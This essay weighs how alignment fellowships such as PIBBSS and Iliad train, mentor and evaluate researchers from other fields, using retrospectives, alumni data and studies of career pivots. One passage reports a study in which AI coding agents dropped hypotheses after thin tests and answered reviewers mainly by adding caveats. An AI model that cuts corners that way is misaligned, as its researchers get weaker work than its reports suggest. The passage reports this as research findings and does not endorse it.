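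*Engineering serendipity* (Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, 2021) used electronic badges to record encounters among 15,817 pairs of scientists at a medical research symposium. According to the published summary, scientists were more likely to learn from each other and collaborate effectively if they had some common interests, but people in the same field sometimes saw each other as competitors. An organiser should therefore pair an ecologist with somebody who already cares about groups of interacting agents, rather than with any available engineer. A fellowship could easily copy the three poster questions.

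AFFINE, a month-long alignment seminar that first ran in 2026, relied on its 30 participants to teach each other, using an app to announce which topics they could explain. The organisers argue that there are too few good mentors and that close mentoring discourages independence. Even so, they brought in mentors for talks and advice, and next time they want every participant to have one as a point of contact. Peer teaching spreads what a group already knows, so newcomers can't use it to find out what alignment researchers need.

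### Teaching before research

PIBBSS's 2022 fellows took part in a six-week reading group on AI risk before the fellowship began. The organisers did better than they had expected at introducing newcomers to alignment, including people from distant fields. They also arranged introductory lectures on information theory and on the theory of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, but these did not make up for the machine-learning background that fellows on prosaic projects lacked.

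For 2023 the organisers planned to add lessons on machine-learning algorithms and interpretability, which are closer to what those fellows had been missing. They also planned to support prosaic projects more and to give more weight to machine-learning experience when choosing fellows for them. Selecting for experience is the quickest of these fixes, but it excludes some of the outsiders the fellowship was set up to find. By 2024 more projects dealt with present-day machine-learning systems, but fellows were also more senior by then, and PIBBSS has not said how much its teaching contributed.

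Iliad, which runs alignment programmes for mathematicians and theoretical scientists, now separates teaching from research. In early 2026, Iliad and PIBBSS piloted a six-week residency in which researchers worked with mentors and aimed to finish with a research proposal. The organisers offered 35 directions, marked 20 as more developed, and left the rest largely for residents to define. According to Iliad's *Announcing: Iliad Intensive + Iliad Fellowship*, the residency has since been replaced by a month-long taught course, called the Intensive, and a three-month mentored fellowship. People who do very well on the course have a route into the fellowship.

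If the Dovetail estimate is roughly right, this split makes sense, because fellows who need three months to get oriented have no time left for research. But it also keeps them away from a job or laboratory for another month. For autumn 2026, Iliad scheduled the fellowship to start alongside a course and invited fellows to drop in on lectures. That saves time, but fellows may start work on a question before they learn that it is a poor one.

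The course covers topics including learning theory, interpretability, agent foundations and debate. Around 20 people helped write the materials, which Iliad has published as one-day modules. The course won't suit everyone who applies to PIBBSS, since Iliad selects for excellence in mathematics, theoretical physics and theoretical computer science. Iliad describes it as having more mathematics and less coding than ARENA, a course on alignment engineering. An ecologist who has never trained a network would have to learn how elsewhere, or find another way to get the experiment built.

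### What coding agents change

AI coding agents may now provide that other way. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was built to handle. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

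The agents handled the engineering very well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The only technical obstacle that needed a manual fix was a bug in the software that ran them. Of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

Both of the agents' papers were clearly rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' early hypotheses resembled those the human researchers had started with, but the agents abandoned them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. In the persona project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

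Agents like these could do much of the coding for an expert from another field. But a biologist still has to decide what counts as a mutation in a neural network, and an agent can run hundreds of experiments on a bad definition. Training for outside experts should therefore spend less time on writing code and more on judging experiments, including how to tell when a negative result is too weak to mean anything.

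It is less certain that people will keep choosing the question. The AFFINE organisers expect them to, because models do best on well-specified problems with easily checked answers. Kirgis and colleagues did not test this, since people wrote both questions. Two papers are also a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had produced the work and had their own answers in mind. A further run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways, but companies have released stronger models since. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan call the findings tentative and plan to repeat the tests regularly. For now, a fellow can reasonably let an agent build the experiment if somebody who knows the target problem checks the question and the first results.

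### Checks during the project

In 2023 PIBBSS began asking fellows to write reports at the start, middle and end of the programme. Each report set out the research goal, the plan, the theory of change, a pre-mortem and any progress. In a pre-mortem, the writer imagines that the project has failed and explains why. Nora and Dusan believe that the reports helped fellows considerably and increased the amount and quality of their research.

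The theory of change is the section most likely to expose a relevance gap, but a fellow can complete every section and still have an irrelevant project. Someone who knows the target problem has to read the report and raise objections.

People hear objections to their ideas sooner when they share an office. In 2022, fellows could choose whether to work from Prague. The 2023 fellows worked remotely for the first half of the programme and then spent six weeks together there, and the 2024 fellows spent three months at an AI safety office in London. Nora and Dusan thought the time together contributed significantly to the fellows' research and to their understanding of AI risk. One fellow counted about ten new actual or potential collaborators from the programme.

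Residencies are expensive, though. PIBBSS pays its fellows in Cape Town $3,000 a month and covers accommodation, workday meals and a return flight. Fellows must also commit full time. In 2024 the organisers cut the closing retreat because the budget was tight, and later realised it had been more valuable than they thought.

The 2023 fellowship ended with a symposium that drew about 170 visitors. It gave fellows a deadline and showed their work to outsiders much sooner than a journal would have, which helped with the slow publication that had troubled the first cohort. But a closing symposium comes too late to check relevance, because the fellowship is over by the time anyone objects. The leader of the Dovetail fellowship wished that fellows had presented their projects to each other a few weeks in. A rough talk at that stage, with someone from the target field in the audience, would probably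 do more to keep a project relevant than a polished one at the end.

### An invented example

The ecologist, mentor and results in the ecologist's report below are fictional. The ecologist studies lakes, some of which recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a sudden collapse. Slow recovery can therefore be a warning sign, and the ecologist wonders whether groups of AI agents show a similar sign before they fail.

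The mentor, who works on monitoring AI agents, read the first draft and replied that nobody who oversees agents needs to know whether the agents resemble lakes. Overseers already count errors, and they would want a second signal only if it warned them earlier without raising more false alarms.

| Heading | First draft | After the mentor's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Find out whether groups of AI agents recover more slowly from disturbances before they fail, as lakes do | Find out whether slower recovery warns of failure earlier than a rising error count does, at the same rate of false alarms |
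| Plan | Have five agents maintain a shared program. Gradually cut the number of messages they can send, plant a small bug after each cut and time the repair | Keep the same set-up, but count errors as well. Add runs with no cuts, to see how often each signal raises a false alarm |
| Theory of change | A general principle of collapse would improve our understanding of AI risk | If slow recovery gives earlier warning, overseers add it to the monitor that halts the agents. If it doesn't, they keep counting errors |
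| Pre-mortem | The agents turned out to be too different from lakes | The agents failed suddenly after one bad instruction, with no decline to detect. Or the result held only for message limits, which real deployments don't use |
| Progress | Read the literature on lakes | Finished ten pilot runs. Six groups failed, two of them without slowing down first, so the next runs will include sudden failures on purpose |

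## What the results show and who should judge relevance

The fictional ecologist was lucky to have a mentor who knew what overseers of AI agents need. Real programmes depend on the same kind of judgement. Nearly all the published evidence about PIBBSS is the opinion of people who ran the fellowship or mentored in it.

### Three cohorts

PIBBSS published a retrospective on the 2022 fellowship, Nora and Dusan wrote one on 2023, and PIBBSS published another on 2024.

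| Cohort | Fellows | What the organisers reported | What the mentors reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20 | 6–10 made interesting progress; 11–15 gained significant exposure to AI risk | Of 10 who answered, 8 called it an equal or better use of their time, including 6 who called it better |
| 2023 | 18 | Considerably more excitement about research output than in 2022; fellows had about three more years of research experience on average | Quotations, but no counts |
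| 2024 | 12 listed | More senior fellows, more work ready to publish, more projects on present-day machine-learning systems | 6 of 8 rated outcomes 7/10 or higher; 8 of 9 were "somewhat" or "pretty" likely to want to mentor again; a majority found mentoring more useful than their typical work |

PIBBSS does not appear to have published a retrospective on its 2025 or 2026 fellowships.

The 2022 survey lacks responses from four of the 14 mentors. Even if all four were dissatisfied, 8 of 14 still thought the fellowship was at least as good as whatever else they would have done, so that result is fairly robust. But it is weak evidence about relevance, because mentors said they valued new perspectives on their own research and contact with possible collaborators, both of which they could get from a fellow whose project failed.

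The surveys can't show a trend either. In both 2022 and 2024, most mentors who answered preferred mentoring to their other work, but PIBBSS gave no count for 2024, published no counts at all for 2023, and reported a rating of outcomes only for 2024. One quotation from 2024 is unusually informative because the mentor compared a fellow's work with research outside the programme, calling it "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp" (mechanistic interpretability), which is good but not exceptional. That comparison is easier to use as evidence than a 2023 mentor's estimate that one fellow had a 20% chance of clearly surpassing everyone else in alignment.

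Organisers have a reason to judge generously, since they need money for the next cohort. Mentors may be generous too, because they have the final say over which fellows they take.

If the improvement after 2022 was real, three extra years of research experience might explain all of it. But the organisers also changed the reporting, the location and the group of mentors, and hired a programme director in 2024. With about 50 fellows in total and no comparison group, nobody can tell which change helped.

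In 2024, after stepping down as PIBBSS's leader, Nora Ammann wrote in a comment on *Why I funded PIBBSS* that after two years she "wasn't entirely happy with our concrete research outputs". This is compatible with the 2023 retrospective, because output can improve a great deal and still disappoint. But anyone who read only the retrospective would probably have formed a more favorable impression.

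PIBBSS could still build a rough comparison group. In 2022, about 60 of the 121 applicants went on to work tasks, about 40 had interviews and 20 became fellows. The organisers could ask the other 20 or so interviewees what they have worked on since. The fellows were presumably stronger applicants on average, so the comparison would overstate the programme's effect, but it would be much more informative than no comparison.

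### Reading the research instead

Outsiders wouldn't need to trust anyone's ratings if they could read the projects. The reader who asked why the 2022 retrospective linked to so little research made roughly this complaint. The organisers replied that detailed evaluation was difficult when outputs were partial or when only the mentor fully understood the reasons for a project. They also wanted fellows and mentors to decide what to release. They did link to updates from one team, and offered to discuss a fuller evaluation with project evaluators, with some restrictions on sharing it.

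The reply is a reasonable explanation of why the work was missing, but it gives no way to check the estimate of 6–10 fellows. A project also fails the test of legibility, at least for now, if only the mentor can explain why it matters.

PIBBSS has since become more open. Nora and Dusan listed the 2023 projects by name and noted that one fellow had submitted no written work. The 2024 retrospective links to talks, one full paper and a few shorter or unfinished write-ups. An applied safety researcher could now rate much of both cohorts' work for relevance in a week, but nobody seems to have done so.

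### Three ways to succeed

A fellowship can produce research that helps answer an alignment question, bring a capable person into the field, or start a research direction that nobody was pursuing. The 2024 cohort shows that a project can easily do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Shaun Raviv spent that fellowship learning about AI safety to prepare for future journalism. The project produced no alignment result to assess, so it fails on research relevance, but it may still prove an excellent use of three months if Raviv goes on to explain the subject well to a large audience. Aron Vallinder studied how cooperation evolves among language models that pass on behaviour culturally, and a conference on multi-agent systems accepted the work as an extended abstract. The project is relevant to how groups of AI agents behave, but PIBBSS described it as consistent with the path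 Vallinder was already on, so it was not much of a career change.

Matthew Clarke's move from biomedical research to interpretability worked well as a career change and led to relevant research. It opened fewer new research directions, because interpretability researchers were already studying the tools Clarke examined.

Martín Soto's 2023 project is nearly the reverse. Soto looked for an algorithm for "updateless" decisions, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning what it now knows. The resulting algorithm had many of the properties Soto wanted but lacked some important ones, and the project helped show which of those properties conflict. This is real progress on a theoretical question few people study, but a developer could not use it to decide whether to release a model next month.

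Refine's score of zero out of five counted only new directions, which is partly why it looks so much worse than anything PIBBSS reported. An organiser who wants to know about the relevance gap should score new directions separately. That yardstick currently has the least data, because "interesting progress" and "outcomes" could refer to any of the three yardsticks.

### Where alumni go

It is easier to count the jobs former fellows take than to judge whether their research is relevant to alignment. PIBBSS (2026) lists Anthropic, UK AISI, Oxford, Harvard and Google among the places where former fellows have taken positions, but doesn't report how many went to each or how many left AI safety.

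Christopher Clay collected 647 profiles of participants and alumni from nine fellowships for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* About 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety. Clay extracted the data with AI tools and judged by eye who counted, and therefore calls the figure directional. It combines all nine programmes, and Clay published no separate rate for PIBBSS, which accounted for only 31 of the profiles.

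The sample includes only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn. PIBBSS had supported around 50 researchers before its 2025 round, so the 31 profiles leave out many of its alumni. People who returned to ecology or philosophy have less reason to list a three-month AI safety fellowship, so the true rate is probably lower than 80%. Clay also estimated that 4.5% of the fellows, or around 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. A few of them may now be making AI more capable, which an organiser would be unlikely to count as success.

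Clay leaves open the harder question of what these people would have done without the fellowship. Somebody who applies for an AI safety fellowship already wants to work on AI safety, and five of the 31 PIBBSS alumni had done another such fellowship first. The 2022 organisers believed they had made a significant difference to 12 of 20 fellows, many of whom had known little about AI risk before. That is plausible, but it is the organisers' own estimate. Even after taking a job in AI safety, a philosopher may still struggle to turn their expertise into alignment research questions.

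### What changing fields costs

Research on scientists in general gives some idea of what these fellows risk. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill et al., Nature, 2025) found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work had. One explanation with some support is that researchers leave expertise, reputation and contacts behind in their old field.

The finding is a poor measure of relevance to alignment. Low citation counts may mean that outsiders do weaker work, or that insiders ignore them. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), which reviews the working-paper version, raises other concerns, including that the rewards of a pivot might arrive later and that the analysis under-explored the benefits of pivoting. An alignment project might also matter a lot to one safety team and never attract many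 citations.

Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, studied people who change fields before they have established a reputation. They analysed 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at a large American university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's last degree was in a different subject from the programme. The researchers measured the distance between subjects using a published comparison of word frequencies in about ten million abstracts. The distance is zero for the same subject, 0.32 from physics to astronomy, and 0.64 from psychology to neuroscience.

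With controls for grades, test scores, demographics and the programme applied to, each unit of distance lowered the chance of admission by 2.6 percentage points. The average pivot had a distance of 0.305, so it lowered the chance by about 0.8 percentage points. Since the university admitted 15% of applicants, that is a relative drop of 5.3%, about the same as for a grade average 0.06 points lower.

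Among students who enrolled, the average pivoter graduated at a rate 10.7% lower at any given time. Pivoters published about as much as other students and were cited about as often. They were no more likely to reach the top fifth of their cohort on the main measure, which counts against the hope that outsiders make up for failing more often by occasionally producing something extraordinary.

In these data, a recommender in the target field is a rough counterpart to a mentor. The penalty per unit of distance was 0.035 for applicants without such a recommender and 0.009, about three-quarters less, for applicants with one. The difference was not statistically significant on the main measure of distance, though it was on the two alternatives. Even if the difference is real, the recommender may have persuaded the committee without making the applicant better prepared. The result mildly supports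 finding newcomers a sponsor inside alignment, but it is not evidence that the sponsor improves their research.

PIBBSS fellows usually have more training than a doctoral applicant and less to lose than an established professor, and most can go home after three months. Xiang and colleagues studied one university, and they caution that unmeasured traits, such as a taste for novelty, might lead people both to change fields and to leave a programme. Alignment is young and has few required courses, so a lack of formal training may matter less there than in a doctorate. But fellows without machine-learning experience had trouble in 2022, which suggests that it still matters.

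### The dispute over filters

Screening for relevance can lead a programme to reject the unfamiliar ideas it was set up to find, but without screening it may pay outsiders to continue their old research under a new title. The most direct argument about this tradeoff is in the replies to a 2024 grant announcement.

Ryan Kidd of MATS, a larger fellowship that trains alignment researchers, gave PIBBSS $25,000 and explained why in *Why I funded PIBBSS*. He thought PIBBSS mainly supported basic research that existing institutions neglect, some of which was unlikely to succeed but might be critical if alignment turned out to be much harder than he expected. MATS was poorly suited to supporting this kind of research because it chose people to fit established mentors' preferences rather than for their own research ideas. Kidd also hoped PIBBSS would develop "connectors", people who link exploratory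 theory to experiments and sometimes start new lines of research. He thought their training should ideally last 12 to 24 months, far longer than a PIBBSS fellowship.

Kidd's main worry was that PIBBSS might drift towards mainstream interpretability and stop supporting strange ideas. He had not examined how it selected applicants, and he urged it to publish the process and ask for criticism. He also admitted that he didn't really know how to evaluate speculative basic research and would rather defer to experts, including PIBBSS. Deferring is understandable in a donor, but it means his grant adds little independent evidence that the research is relevant.

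An interpretability researcher who had mentored for PIBBSS disagreed about the drift, but gave a good reason to worry about strict selection. A programme that takes the top 10% of applicants by conventional measures of competence is unlikely to also get the 10% with the most unusual backgrounds. If the two traits were unrelated, only one applicant in a hundred would be in both groups, or about one person in PIBBSS's 2022 pool.

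Ammann had watched many compelling theoretical projects produce nothing tangible because nothing forced their authors to turn abstract notions into predictions about a real system. She wanted roughly 10–15% of the cohort to do empirical machine learning, but would start to worry above 20%. She still favoured studying intelligence in many kinds of system and from many perspectives, and didn't want to reject a theory merely because nobody could test it yet.

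Outsiders are especially prone to this failure. A fellow has years of practice with one set of questions and a department that rewards answers to them. Like the fisheries economists, fellows therefore tend to choose the familiar version of a project unless somebody objects.

Adam Scholl asked whether a demand for quick feedback would have excluded Darwin, Carnot or Shannon. Lucas Teixeira, then PIBBSS's research director, thought it would not, and suspected that Carnot and Shannon had benefited from the practical engineering of their day. He added that the fellowship shouldn't be limited to his own taste. The fellowship was meant to take more risks than PIBBSS's longer affiliate programme. It used a selection committee, and mentors made the final decisions.

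That arrangement protects fellows from one director's preferences but leaves them dependent on their mentors' preferences. The committee doesn't fully solve this problem. According to Dušan Nešić, it draws on board members, alumni, mentors and others who have worked extensively with PIBBSS. These people are likely to share some of its assumptions. Clem von Stengel, who led the 2024 fellowship, agreed that PIBBSS was not very good at opening its selection to criticism, and thought people outside AI safety should also join the discussion.

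Some disagreements about relevance come from disagreements about the future. Another commenter doubted that agent foundations would matter even if it succeeded, because AI companies would use easier methods that depend on AI improving slowly. Kidd answered that such theory could help people check alignment research done by AI systems during a pause in development. A theorem might therefore be highly relevant to a mentor who expects a pause and useless to one who doesn't, and reading the proof carefully wouldn't settle their disagreement.

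Judges also seem to respond to the setting they work in. *Evaluating interdisciplinary research* reports that reviewers don't consistently punish or reward papers that cross disciplines, and that the differences are modest. Such papers received higher evaluations at journals that describe themselves as interdisciplinary, whether the papers crossed fields in their topic or in the knowledge they drew on. The study couldn't establish cause, but it is a reason to doubt that experts are necessarily hostile to outside work.

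### Dividing the judgement

Programmes could resolve much of the dispute over relevance by using different tests at different stages. At admission, fit with a mentor's agenda is too narrow a test. An applicant should only need to name a target problem and a result that would count against the idea. After a few weeks, someone should also ask who would use the project's findings and what they would do differently.

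The mentor can help judge relevance but shouldn't be the only judge, because someone who has spent years on an agenda is poorly placed to say that it doesn't matter. The best judge is someone who would have to act on the result, such as a person who tests models before release or, for theoretical work, a researcher who would build on it. A specialist from the fellow's own field, such as an ecologist, should check the science because a tester may miss errors in it, but that specialist has no particular insight into what testers need.

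When judges disagree about a project because they expect different futures, they should write down the scenario in which it would matter. A fellowship can then decide how many projects to support for a world with a long pause and how many for a world without one, instead of rejecting projects for whichever world its current mentors think is less likely.

PIBBSS could test this arrangement with little effort. A year after a fellowship ends, it could remove the names from its project reports, mix them with reports from another programme, and ask a few applied researchers with no connection to either which results would change something they do. The wait allows for the months that newcomers spend getting up to speed, a problem that *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* also describes. Applied researchers would still undervalue some theoretical work, so PIBBSS should ask theorists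 about those projects separately. It would at least learn how many projects were judged relevant by people who had not chosen them.
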